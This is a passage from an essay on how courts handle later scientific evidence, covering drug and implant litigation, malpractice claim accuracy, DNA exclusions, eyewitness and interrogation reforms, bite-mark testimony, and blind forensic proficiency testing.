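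Cases about drugs and chemicals are harder because the best evidence is often about groups. Say that 100 in every 100,000 people get a certain disease anyway, and that 150 in every 100,000 get it if they take a particular drug. The relative risk (RR) is 1.5, and the drug caused about 50 of the 150 cases. Each patient has a one-in-three chance of being among those 50, so all 150 should lose. At a relative risk of 3, the drug caused 200 of 300 cases, and all 300 patients should win. In general,

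probability that the drug caused a given case = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

which exceeds 50% only when the relative risk is above 2. A transcript from Texas Courts records a drug company's lawyer making this argument to the state's supreme court in a case about the painkiller Vioxx. The court agreed in 2011.

The formula is rough, partly because a drug may bring on a disease the patient would have developed later anyway. But even with perfect science and perfect jurors, there would be 50 wrong verdicts in the first example and 100 in the second. Usually no test could identify them, so civil courts have no real equivalent of a DNA exclusion.

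### One year to reopen a judgment

A company that loses a federal civil case can appeal, but the judges work from the trial record, as they do in criminal cases. To bring in new facts after a final judgment, the company must normally use Rule 60(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a judge reopen a judgment for reasons that include mistake, fraud and newly discovered evidence. New evidence qualifies only if the party could not, with reasonable diligence, have found it in time to ask for a new trial. Under Rule 60(c), the party must also file the motion within a reasonable time, and no more than a year after the judgment. The U.S. Court of International Trade's *Rule 60. Relief from a Judgment or Order* has the same grounds and deadline.

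A convicted defendant has three years to file the equivalent federal motion and can later seek habeas corpus or clemency, neither of which is available to the loser of a civil case.

A study of whether a product causes disease can take several years, so it will usually miss the deadline. Even a study that appears in time may not count as newly discovered evidence. In *Greene v. Gassman et al*, a federal judge held that the rule covers evidence that existed at the time of judgment but was discovered later, but not events after the judgment.

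Rule 60(b) also has a catch-all for "any other reason that justifies relief", with no fixed time limit. In *BLOM Bank SAL v. Honickman* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court quoted a 1950 decision that "there must be an end to litigation someday" and confirmed that litigants can't use the catch-all to get round the one-year limit. It applies only where the specific grounds do not, and only in extraordinary circumstances.

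### Breast implants

Silicone breast implants went on sale in the United States in the 1960s, before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could require proof that such devices were safe. In 1977 a woman whose implants had ruptured received $170,000, according to the *Chronology of Silicone Breast Implants* from Frontline, a US television documentary series. In 1984 a San Francisco jury found that silicone had given Maria Stern an autoimmune disease and awarded her about $1.7 million. Her experts had a theory of how silicone could cause the disease, but nobody had yet compared large groups of women with and without implants.

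Larger awards followed. In December 1991 a jury awarded Mariann Hopkins $840,000 in compensation and $6.5 million in punitive damages (Los Angeles Times, *$7.3 Million Awarded in Lawsuit Over Dow Corning Breast Implants*). The FDA then restricted sales because the manufacturers had not shown that implants were safe, which is different from finding that implants caused disease. A year after the Hopkins verdict, a Houston jury awarded Pamela Johnson $25 million. Lawsuits against Dow Corning, the leading manufacturer, rose from 137 at the end of 1991 to 12,359 at the end of 1993.

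In March 1994, Dow Corning and two other manufacturers signed a $3.75 billion settlement, the largest in any US product liability case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$3.75-Billion Settlement of Implant Suits Is OKd* (1994). Contributions from other companies later brought the fund to more than $4 billion. Women with certain illnesses could claim set amounts without proving that implants had caused their illnesses.

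The first major study appeared three months later. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic used medical records from Olmsted County, Minnesota. According to The Rheumatologist, the diagnoses were reliable because patients there with rare diseases almost always go to the clinic. Connective tissue disease had developed at the same rate in women with implants (5 of 749) as in similar women without them (10 of 1,498). With so few cases, the true relative risk could have been anywhere from about 0.3 to 3, so the study alone could not rule out a doubling. But in 1995 a much larger Harvard study found no increase, and by the end of that year more than 20 studies and abstracts had found no link with autoimmune illness.

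The Institute of Medicine's *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (1999), a review requested by Congress, found 17 epidemiological reports that consistently showed no increased risk of connective tissue disease. It estimated that at least 1.5 million American women had implants. At the rate in the Mayo study, about 10,000 of them would have had such a disease even if implants were harmless, and each could truthfully tell a jury that she was healthy before the operation and ill afterwards.

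The committee also found that ruptures, painful scarring and repeat operations were common, so many plaintiffs had suffered real injuries from their implants. *Institute of Medicine Report on Breast Implants*, a critical summary on a consumer website, objects that the committee did no new research. *Breast Implants*, from the National Center for Health Research, says that research in 2011 showed implants increase the risk of a rare lymphoma. That finding is a reason not to treat the 1999 report as a complete answer on safety, though it does not support the earlier claims about lupus or arthritis.

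### What happened to the money

Later cases moved towards the science, but unevenly. Dow Corning had won only 8 of its first 15 trials by the end of 1995. In December 1996 a federal judge in Oregon, advised by independent scientists, excluded the evidence that implants caused disease and dismissed 70 claims. By August 1997, manufacturers were winning 80% of cases, according to Frontline. In December 1998 a panel of experts appointed by Sam Pointer, the judge in charge of the federal implant cases, concluded that the evidence did not show that implants cause disease. Yet that same month Nevada's highest court upheld compensation for a woman with neurological symptoms, and a month later a federal jury in Washington, D.C., awarded $10 million for another illness.

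Earlier winners kept their awards. The Supreme Court declined to hear Dow Corning's appeal against Hopkins's $7.34 million, The Gray Sheet's *In Brief* reported.

Brenda Toole still received an award even though her case was open when Pointer's experts reported. Her implants had ruptured, and surgeons had repeatedly removed lumps of silicone. She also said that the silicone had made her generally ill. An appeal court threw out her first award in 1993. A second jury gave her $6 million, including $3.5 million in punitive damages. Pointer, who was also her trial judge, removed the punitive damages and offered her a choice between $1 million and a new trial. She chose the trial, but the case was delayed about four years, mainly to wait for the court's neutral experts. In 1999 she accepted the $1 million instead.

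Baxter, the company Toole had sued, asked for a new trial under Rule 60(b), complaining that she had been able to watch the science develop and then take the safe sum. In *Toole v. Baxter Healthcare Corporation*, Judge Barkett (2000) upheld Pointer's refusal, eighteen months after the Institute of Medicine's report. She wrote that some of the new evidence supported Toole and the rest mostly added to or contradicted what jurors had already heard. The opinion quotes an earlier description of a trial as "a resolution of an immediate dispute on the basis of present knowledge", which is close to the contrast Justice Blackmun drew in *Daubert*. The $1 million award may not have been wholly mistaken, because it was a single sum for both the rupture and the disputed illness.

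Settlement money was at least as secure, because a settlement is a contract that later research doesn't normally undo. By the time of the 1999 report, Dow Corning had agreed to pay $3.2 billion and three other companies almost $4 billion, according to California Healthline's *Breast Implants*. Dow Corning had filed for bankruptcy in 1995, and its plan offered $10,000 to $250,000 to women who had already filed disease claims.

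That scheme took effect in June 2004, five years after the Institute of Medicine's report. Claimants had to prove that they had used a Dow Corning product and had an injury that met the plan's definitions, according to the *Brief in Opposition to Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) filed by Dow Silicones Corporation (formerly Dow Corning). The last claims were due in June 2019, and a court ended the programme in December 2024. So the company kept paying under a settlement that reflected what juries might have done in the 1990s.

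### A verdict that stayed open

Barkett quoted that description of a trial from the D.C. Court of Appeals' *Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals v. Oxendine* (1994), a rare case in which new science undid a civil verdict. The case concerned Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug also at issue in *Daubert*. In 1983 a jury awarded Mary Oxendine $750,000 for birth defects. The trial court set the verdict aside twice, and the appeals court restored it both times.

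Merrell Dow could still ask for a review of later research in 1991 only because Oxendine's claim for punitive damages was unresolved, so there was no final judgment. The appeal court said that the company had to meet a rigorous standard, but that the trial judge was wrong to refuse to consider any of the new evidence. The trial court ruled for the company in 1996, thirteen years after the original verdict.

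Other Bendectin plaintiffs lost much sooner. In *Richardson v. Richardson-Merrell, Inc.* (1986), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set aside a second Washington jury's $1.16 million verdict, which followed a trial the court called "a virtual reprise" of Oxendine's. The judge found that scientists had by then essentially settled the question. The litigation was effectively over by the end of 1997, according to FindLaw's *Products Liability Update*.

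### Plaintiffs who sued too early

Early tobacco plaintiffs had the opposite problem. Large studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, but the US Surgeon General did not officially conclude that it was a cause until January 1964. Frank Lartigue's widow sued two cigarette companies in New Orleans over his death. The jury found for the companies in 1960, and a federal appeal court upheld the verdict in 1963. Rule 60(b)'s one-year limit for reopening a case over new evidence ran from the judgment, so it had expired before the Surgeon General's report came out. A final judgment also bars the loser from bringing the same claim again.

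Also in 1960, a Miami jury correctly found that cigarettes had caused Edwin Green's lung cancer, but it ruled for the manufacturer because it decided the company could not have known of the danger. A second jury also found for the company, and Green's family never collected anything. A review of the medical evidence alone would not have changed the first verdict, because that jury had already accepted that smoking caused the cancer.

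Better science did little to help the next generation of smokers in court. By a commonly cited count, private plaintiffs filed about 800 claims up to 1994, won only two trials and lost both on appeal. The companies argued that smokers had known the risk and chosen to take it, and they spent so heavily on lawyers that many plaintiffs gave up. Plaintiffs fared better after the industry's internal documents became public in the mid-1990s. As in the Post Office litigation, the defendants had held much of the important evidence. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. Grady Carter was the first individual smoker to collect a jury award. He received it in 2001, 37 years after the Surgeon General's report.

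Asbestos verdicts changed faster. In 1964 Irving Selikoff and colleagues reported 45 deaths from lung and related cancers in a group of 632 insulation workers, when they would have expected fewer than seven. In 1969 a Texas jury still rejected the claim of Claude Tomplait, an insulation worker. Two years later the same lawyer won for Clarence Borel, who had done the same kind of work. Borel's victory cleared the way for hundreds of thousands of other claims but did not reopen Tomplait's case.

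Some later asbestos claims had the opposite fault. Joseph Gitlin and colleagues (2004) asked independent radiologists to reread 492 chest X-rays from asbestos claims. The plaintiffs' experts had reported possible signs of lung damage in 96% of their readings, and the independent readers did so in 4.5% of theirs. Defendants settled most asbestos claims without a trial, so often no jury compared the two opinions.

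### Checking malpractice claims against expert opinion

Measuring how often civil outcomes are wrong requires a random sample of claims and an independent opinion on each, which famous lawsuits can't provide. *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006) examined 1,452 closed claims from five US insurers. For each claim, a doctor with relevant training spent about an hour and a half reviewing the insurer's file and the medical records, then rated from 1 to 6 how likely it was that a medical error had injured the patient. A rating of 4 or more counted as an error.

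The reviewers found an injury and reached a view on its cause in 1,404 claims:

| Result of the claim | Medical error (889) | No medical error (515) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid | 653 (73%) | 145 (28%) |
| Not paid | 236 (27%) | 370 (72%) |

Of the other claims, 37 involved no injury at all, and six of those received money.

Outcomes therefore matched the reviewers' opinion in about 73% of claims. Mistaken refusals were more common than mistaken payments. About 39% of unpaid claims involved an error, and 18% of paid claims did not. Claims that involved an error were 2.6 times as likely to be paid as claims that did not (73% versus 28%). This likelihood ratio makes payment only modest evidence that the doctor made a mistake. Mistaken payments averaged $313,205, compared with $521,560 for claims that involved an error.

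The same data allow a comparison of settlements and trials:

| How the claim ended | Paid when there was an error | Paid when there was no error | Outcome matched the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of court (1,196) | 77% | 34% | 73% |
| Trial verdict (208) | 43% | 9% | 70% |

At trial, doctors rarely had to pay when the reviewers found no error, but more than half of the patients who had suffered an error received no compensation. Insurers tend to settle the claims they expect to lose, which leaves juries with more of the doubtful ones, so these results don't prove that jurors judge evidence worse than insurers do.

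Most patients injured by negligence never make a claim, so better review of verdicts would not help them. An earlier Harvard study of New York hospitals found that less than 2% of such patients claimed. If 2% claim and 73% of those succeed, only about 1.5% of patients injured by negligence get any compensation.

### Can reviewers stand in for the truth?

To check the doctors' reliability, Studdert and colleagues had a second doctor, unaware of the first opinion, review about a tenth of the files. Agreement on whether there had been an error gave a kappa score of 0.63, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That means the doctors agreed on roughly 83% of claims. If they made mistakes independently and equally often, each was right about 90% of the time. Some of their disagreements with the legal outcome would then be their own mistakes, and the true share of correct outcomes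 would be about 78%, not 73%. This correction is rough because the confidence interval for kappa ran from 0.12 to 0.74. Agreement was good for surgery (kappa 0.80) and poor for missed diagnoses (0.42).

However, the reviewers could see how each claim had ended. They were told to ignore the result, but a large payment may still have made an error look more likely, making the legal system seem more accurate than it was.

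In an earlier study, Troyen Brennan, who also worked on the 2006 paper, and colleagues (1996) largely avoided this problem by using reviews of hospital records that doctors had done separately from the litigation. They followed 46 claims to their conclusion. Patients received money in 5 of the 9 claims where the reviewers had found negligence, 6 of the 13 where treatment had caused an injury without negligence, and 10 of the 24 where it had caused no injury. Merit seemed to make little difference, but nine claims involving negligence are too few to show much, and hospital records leave out the testimony and expert reports in an insurer's file. I would put more weight on the 2006 study, though its 73% could be off by perhaps ten percentage points in either direction.

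Philip Peters (2007) reviewed the research on malpractice trials and found a similar pattern. Doctors won 80% to 90% of trials when reviewers thought the evidence of negligence was weak, about 70% when it was borderline, and about half when it was strong. The 2006 sample included no claims closed after 2004, and nobody seems to have repeated the study on that scale since.

The expert reviewers also judged a slightly different question from the court's, because they looked for medical error rather than negligence. And if a nurse never recorded a crucial delay, the reviewers and the jury may both miss it.

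### Do settlement prices adjust sooner?

Only 15% of the claims in the 2006 study ended in a verdict. Settlements can, in principle, follow the evidence more closely than verdicts. A jury should award full damages if it thinks a claim is 51% likely to be true and nothing if it thinks the chance is 49%, while a settlement can be anywhere in between. Ignoring legal costs, a claim with a 40% chance of winning $1 million is worth about $400,000. If a new study cuts that chance to 20%, the next claim is worth about $200,000 as soon as the lawyers have read the study, but a plaintiff who won last year still keeps the full $1 million.

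The price of a settlement depends on what the parties expect a jury to do, which may have little to do with the truth. The implant manufacturers agreed to pay billions before the main studies appeared because juries were awarding millions to individual women and because they wanted to avoid the cost of fighting each case. In the 2006 study, defending a malpractice claim through trial cost an average of about $113,000. At that rate, trying the roughly 20,000 lawsuits that Dow Corning faced in 1995 would have cost it about $2.3 billion, even if it had won them all.

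There is some evidence that implant settlements adjusted to the science before verdicts did. The revised settlement of November 1995 offered women less while Dow Corning was still losing many of its trials. But payments would probably have fallen whatever the studies had found, because about 440,000 women had registered for the original settlement, far more than the fund could pay in full, and Dow Corning had dropped out. Dow Corning agreed to its $3.2 billion settlement in 1998, when the science was strongly in its favour, partly to get out of bankruptcy. In tobacco cases, individual smokers got almost nothing from settlements for decades after the science was clear, because the companies expected to win at trial.

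I think settlement prices can adjust sooner than verdicts when both sides expect judges and juries to follow the science. Otherwise, settlements repeat the courts' mistakes on a larger scale. In all these disputes, the outcomes of later claims eventually moved closer to the science, with delays ranging from a few years for implants to more than thirty for tobacco. The earlier judgments and settlements almost always stood.

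Secrecy can lengthen the delay. After Maria Stern's trial in 1984, the court sealed the evidence, including Dow Corning's internal documents. The FDA first saw some of those documents in December 1991, when the lawyer who had used them in Stern's and Hopkins's trials handed them over.

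## Do later trials become more accurate even when old verdicts stand?

Civil courts improved their handling of breast implant and tobacco cases without reopening old ones. Criminal courts could also improve without reopening old cases if police arrest fewer innocent people or judges keep more bad evidence from juries.

### Testing suspects before trial

The FBI began testing DNA in 1989, mostly for state and local police. Connors, Lundregan and colleagues (1996), in *Convicted by Juries, Exonerated by Science*, a study for the US Justice Department, include a commentary by Peter Neufeld and Barry Scheck, the founders of the Innocence Project. It gives the FBI's approximate results for sexual assaults over about seven years:

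| Result | Cases | Share of conclusive results |
|---|---|---|
| DNA matched the main suspect | 6,000 | 75% |
| DNA excluded the main suspect | 2,000 | 25% |
| Inconclusive | 2,000 | – |

In most of these cases the police had already arrested the suspect, usually because an eyewitness had identified him. An informal survey of private laboratories found a similar exclusion rate, 26%.

Some people took the 25% as the share of earlier convictions that were wrong. Rockne Harmon, a California prosecutor, objected in the same study that too many variables affect the figure to support that reading. Some excluded suspects were guilty, for instance because the semen came from a consensual partner. Others were innocent but would have been acquitted anyway.

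Neufeld and Scheck allowed for acquittals by assuming that courts would have convicted the excluded men at half the normal rate of about 62%. That gives 620 wrongful convictions. If courts convicted the matched suspects at the full rate, there would be 3,720 correct convictions, and 14% of all convictions would be wrongful. If half the excluded men were guilty, and courts convicted that guilty half at the full rate, the wrongful share falls to about 7%. The 11.6% estimate from Virginia's old sexual assault cases lies between these two figures. Both methods rely on rough assumptions, but they use different data.

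DNA testing before trial therefore probably spared hundreds of innocent men in the FBI's cases alone, which makes it the best-supported example of learning across cases. The tests revealed police mistakes after an arrest. The exclusion rate stayed at about 25% every year, so there is no sign that detectives were getting better at choosing suspects.

DNA testing is now routine, and databases can clear someone even sooner. In 1998, DNA linked two rapes in New Jersey libraries to one attacker and excluded two men the police were holding. But two San Diego prosecutors pointed out in the 1996 study that most of their sexual assault cases involved someone the victim knew, so identity was not in dispute. In a Massachusetts study, the crime laboratory matched DNA to a suspect in only 7.6% of cases, according to Lab Manager's *Paper*.

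### Line-ups and recorded interrogations

Where there is no DNA, fewer wrongful convictions will require better evidence from witnesses and suspects. Garrett, in *Actual Innocence and Wrongful Convictions*, argues that the justice system has learned from exonerations, and points to new rules on both. A 2014 report by the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, recommended that police

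- give every eyewitness the same clear instructions,
- have an officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect run the line-up,
- write down how confident the witness is, and
- record the whole procedure on video.

Experiments support the advice to tell witnesses that the culprit may not be in the line-up. Roy Malpass and Patricia Devine (1981) staged an act of vandalism in front of students and then showed them line-ups. When the vandal was absent, 78% of students picked someone if the instructions implied he was there, compared with 33% if the instructions said he might not be. When he was present, this warning did not reduce correct choices.

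Real line-ups are harder to score because nobody knows whether the suspect is guilty, but researchers can count how often witnesses pick a "filler", someone the police know is innocent. In a field experiment in four US cities, Gary Wells and colleagues (2015) found that witnesses picked a filler in about 18% of line-ups when they saw all the photographs together and about 12% when they saw them one at a time. New Jersey had recommended showing photographs one at a time since 2001. But the National Academy declined to endorse either method, because witnesses who are more reluctant to choose anyone may also miss more guilty suspects.

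The case for recording interrogations rests on false confessions such as those of Henry McCollum and Leon Brown. North Carolina juries convicted the two brothers of raping and murdering an eleven-year-old girl. Detectives and prosecutors said the brothers had volunteered details that only the killers could have known. In 2014, DNA tests cleared both men and implicated someone else. Garrett concludes that the police had supplied the details. With a full recording, jurors can hear who mentioned a detail first.

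In 2003 Illinois became the first state to pass a law requiring police to record interrogations in murder cases, and about thirty states now require recording for at least some crimes. Saul Kassin and colleagues (2014) had 61 police officers question suspects about a staged theft. Officers who knew a camera was running were less likely to play down the seriousness of the offence, a tactic that can encourage innocent people to confess.

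All of this is good evidence that the reforms improve particular steps in an investigation. Showing that they reduced wrongful convictions would require error rates from before and after the reforms, which are much harder to get.

### Why recent error rates are hard to read

Because exonerations typically take more than a decade, most of the errors courts are making now would not come to light until the late 2030s. Suppose courts make 100 correctable errors every year, and 10% of those still undiscovered come to light each year, as in the earlier model of correction. The table shows how many people officials would have cleared by 2026.

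| Year of conviction | 1996 | 2006 | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors stay at 100 a year | 95 | 86 | 63 | 39 |
| A reform halves errors from 2010 | 95 | 86 | 32 | 20 |

The numbers fall steeply in both rows, so a shortage of exonerations from recent trials doesn't show that trials have improved. A fairer method compares convictions at the same age, for example by counting exonerations within five years for convictions from 2001 and from 2021. In the example with the reform, those counts would be 39 and 20. But the comparison works only if people search equally hard in both periods. Conviction integrity units and DNA access laws have multiplied since 2001, while testing before trial has removed many of the errors that were easiest to prove.

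Early DNA testing also makes other mistakes harder to notice. Laboratories now catch many misidentifications in rape cases before trial, so DNA exonerations will become rarer even if robbery witnesses still misidentify people just as often.

Neufeld and Scheck proposed a faster way to find out which police methods lead to the wrong person. Researchers could compare investigations in which DNA cleared the suspect with those in which it implicated him. The DNA results would arrive within months of an arrest, but no national programme appears to collect them.

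### Bite marks

Bite-mark comparison is a useful test of how quickly courts learn, because every major scientific review since 2009 has criticised it. A dentist compares marks on a victim's skin with a suspect's teeth. Morgan (2024), in *Once Bitten, Courts Aren't Shy About Using Bitemark Testimony Again and Again*, traces the practice to *People v. Marx*, a 1975 case in which a California court admitted a comparison with a bite on the victim's nose. The court recognised that bite marks often lack detail but that this one was unusually clear. Later courts relied on the decision to admit much poorer marks.

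Bite mark comparison became famous in 1979, when it helped convict the serial killer Ted Bundy. All four dentists who linked Bundy to a mark later contributed to wrongful convictions in other cases. The Innocence Project counts at least 36 wrongful convictions involving bite marks, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court refuses to hear bite mark case*. Nobody knows how many trials used the method, so this count doesn't give an error rate.

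In 2009 the National Academy of Sciences found no scientific basis for concluding that a bite mark could have come from only one person. Sotomayor (2024), in *McCrory v. Alabama*, noted that the Academy also criticised the courts for relying on "earlier decisions rather than facts established at a hearing". In 2016 a panel of scientists advising the president reported that examiners could not even agree on which injuries were human bites, and it saw little prospect of making the method valid.

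NIST, the federal agency for measurement standards, then reviewed more than 400 publications. In a 2022 draft, which it finalised the next year with minor changes, it found no good support for three assumptions:

- each person's front teeth leave a unique pattern,
- skin records that pattern accurately, and
- examiners can use the mark to tell who could or could not have made it.

Even so, Morgan wrote in June 2024 that no US court had ruled bite marks inadmissible. Texas was the only jurisdiction whose courts kept them out, on the recommendation of the state's forensic science commission. According to Fox News (2015), a New York judge heard lengthy testimony from both sides after the 2009 report and still admitted a bite mark comparison in a murder case.

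Precedent makes this kind of error persist. A judge who asks whether courts accept a method will find earlier rulings that accepted it, and each new ruling adds to the list. Even if a hundred judges rely on *Marx*, the evidence behind their rulings has been examined only once.

Forensic dentists have changed more than judges have. Their professional board no longer lets members say that a particular person made a bite mark, only that they exclude the person, do not exclude the person, or can't tell. This is an improvement, but Morgan argues that it has also helped keep the method in use, because courts treat the board, many of whose members do bite-mark work themselves, as the relevant scientific community.

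English judges accepted the weaker version of bite-mark evidence in 2025. A jury had convicted Sian Hedges and her partner, Jack Benham, of murdering her 18-month-old son. A dentist testified that a mark on the boy's back was probably a bite. He ruled out Benham's teeth but said Hedges's could have made it, because she had a rotated canine. Sharp (2025), in *R v Hedges*, wrote for the Court of Appeal that the science was robust enough to exclude a suspect or include one among the possible biters, but not to identify the biter.

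The bite-mark evidence excluded Benham, which amounted to identifying Hedges, because nobody else had been in the caravan. NIST had found no good evidence that examiners can even exclude a person as the source of a bite mark. The trial judge admitted the evidence partly because courts had generally done so before. However, the appeal judges thought the case against Hedges was very strong without the bite mark, so it may not have changed the verdict.

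Some American judges have become blunter about old cases. An Alabama jury convicted Charles McCrory of murdering his wife in 1985, after a dentist matched his teeth to marks on her arm. The dentist later withdrew his testimony, and two other dentists said the injury was not a human bite. The state courts still refused a new trial. On 21 September 2026 a federal judge vacated the conviction, calling bite-mark analysis "rank speculation" that would be inadmissible today (Segura and Smith, 2026, *Prosecutors Want to Keep a Man in Prison for His Wife's Murder*). Alabama asked him to reconsider, and McCrory was still in prison in late October.

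Two other men benefited that year, though both could still face retrials. Louisiana's supreme court upheld a ruling that had overturned Jimmie Duncan's conviction and death sentence (Kissinger, 2026, *Jimmie Duncan Deserves His Life Back*). Robert Lyons left an Oregon jail after 37 years, under a new state law on discredited forensic methods. The dentist in his case had never examined bite marks on a body before and was involved because a detective was one of his patients, according to *A 1989 Eugene murder conviction relied on junk science* (Wilson, 2026).

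Bite-mark examiners often dismiss the known wrongful convictions because the trials took place in 2006 or earlier. The lack of newer cases may reflect better practice, or it may reflect how long exonerations take.

### The 2023 change to Rule 702

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in US federal courts. After *Daubert* in 1993, judges were supposed to check that an expert's method was reliable before letting the jury hear the testimony. Many judges instead left jurors to weigh doubts about the method.

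An amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702 that took effect on 1 December 2023 requires the side calling an expert to show that the testimony "more likely than not" meets the rule's requirements. The expert's opinion must also reflect a reliable application of the method to the facts. A judge who thinks there is only a 30% chance that a method is reliable can no longer leave the question to the jury. The committee that drafted the change also warned forensic experts against claiming certainty when their method is subjective.

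Firearms evidence shows how uneven the response has been. Examiners compare microscopic marks on bullets to decide whether a particular gun fired them. According to Stuckey (2025), courts began to question this evidence seriously only in the last few years, long after the critical reports of 2009 and 2016. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court held that an examiner could say the marks were consistent with a gun but not that the gun had fired the bullet. That ruling applied a state standard and came before the federal amendment took effect. In October 2025, a federal judge in Florida let an examiner testify to a potential match in a murder trial, according to *Judge* (Mealey's, 2025).

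It is too early to say whether the amendment has made verdicts more accurate. Most criminal trials take place in state courts, which have their own rules, though several states have adopted similar wording. The rule also does little for the many defendants who plead guilty before any hearing on the science.

Excluding weak science can do harm if jurors then rely on worse evidence. Edward Imwinkelried, a law professor, warned in the 1996 study that strict limits on new techniques such as DNA typing would leave courts dependent on eyewitnesses. His warning is less persuasive for bite marks, which add almost no reliable information.

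Other countries have been slow too. *Some common forensics techniques aren't as reliable as courts presume* (Loriggio, 2026) describes research by the Canadian law professor Sara Gordon, who found that sniffer dogs, ballistics and bloodstain analysis are less reliable than many people assume.

### Why experience teaches so little

Jurors usually don't find out whether their verdict was right, whereas a weather forecaster who predicts rain finds out the next day.

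If a judge presides over trials that end in 500 convictions, 10 of them wrong, and officials eventually correct 5% of such errors, the judge has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of ever learning that even one was wrong. The news would typically arrive more than a decade later, when the judge might have retired and would barely remember the witnesses. In 1994 Justice Antonin Scalia defended the death penalty by citing the girl's murder in the McCollum case, and DNA cleared McCollum twenty years later.

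Forensic examiners can get misleading feedback. If a dentist testifies that a suspect's teeth match a bite mark and the jury convicts, the verdict seems to confirm the match, although the dentist's testimony helped to produce it. Fifty such convictions might make the dentist more confident, even though none of them independently checked the match.

Even direct tests of a forensic method may not persuade people whose work depends on it. Mary Bush, a dental researcher in Buffalo, studied bite marks on cadavers and found that skin distorted them in unpredictable ways. According to Morgan, forensic dentists praised her work until defence lawyers began to cite it, and Bush says that supporters of bite-mark analysis then bullied her and her colleagues.

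The people who make mistakes rarely pay damages for them. US prosecutors and judges have broad immunity from lawsuits over their work in court, and witnesses generally can't be sued for what they say there. Police officers can be sued, but their employers nearly always pay. Joanna Schwartz (2014) studied 44 large US police departments and found that officers personally paid 0.02% of the money that people won in civil rights cases. One reason for these protections is that full personal liability might discourage honest witnesses and officers. But a city that pays compensation fifteen years after a bad investigation has little influence over the detective who led it.

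### Blind tests in Houston

Laboratories can create the missing feedback by giving examiners cases with known answers. Most already run proficiency tests, but the examiners know they are being tested and may take extra care. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) said that examiners at every other crime laboratory in the country knew when they were being tested.

The centre is a public laboratory independent of the police. It replaced a police laboratory whose DNA section had closed in 2002 after auditors found serious problems. In 2015 the centre's quality staff began adding mock cases to the normal workload. They make the evidence and paperwork look like an ordinary police submission, so the examiner doesn't know the case is a test.

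*Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) covers 376 fingerprints in 144 blind test cases over about two and a half years. The examiners never matched a print to the wrong person. Even if every print gave them a chance to make that mistake, a true error rate of up to about 0.8% could still have produced no errors in 376 attempts. The result is reassuring about one laboratory, but it doesn't show that fingerprint examiners are infallible.

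The firearms results are harder to interpret. Between December 2015 and June 2021, examiners made 570 determinations in 51 blind cases without a wrong result. But when the bullets or cartridge cases had come from the same gun, or from different guns, the examiners answered "inconclusive" about 40% of the time. That may be the right answer for damaged evidence. It can also hide weak performance, because examiners can avoid errors by not deciding difficult cases. An inconclusive answer can also leave an innocent suspect under suspicion when a clear one would have helped.

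Blind testing helps because examiners soon learn whether they were right, without relying on a verdict. It can reveal a careless examiner or an unreliable procedure before either has contributed to years of convictions. It can't test whether an eyewitness in a real case identified the right person, and no court tests juries this way by mixing trials with known answers into their real work.
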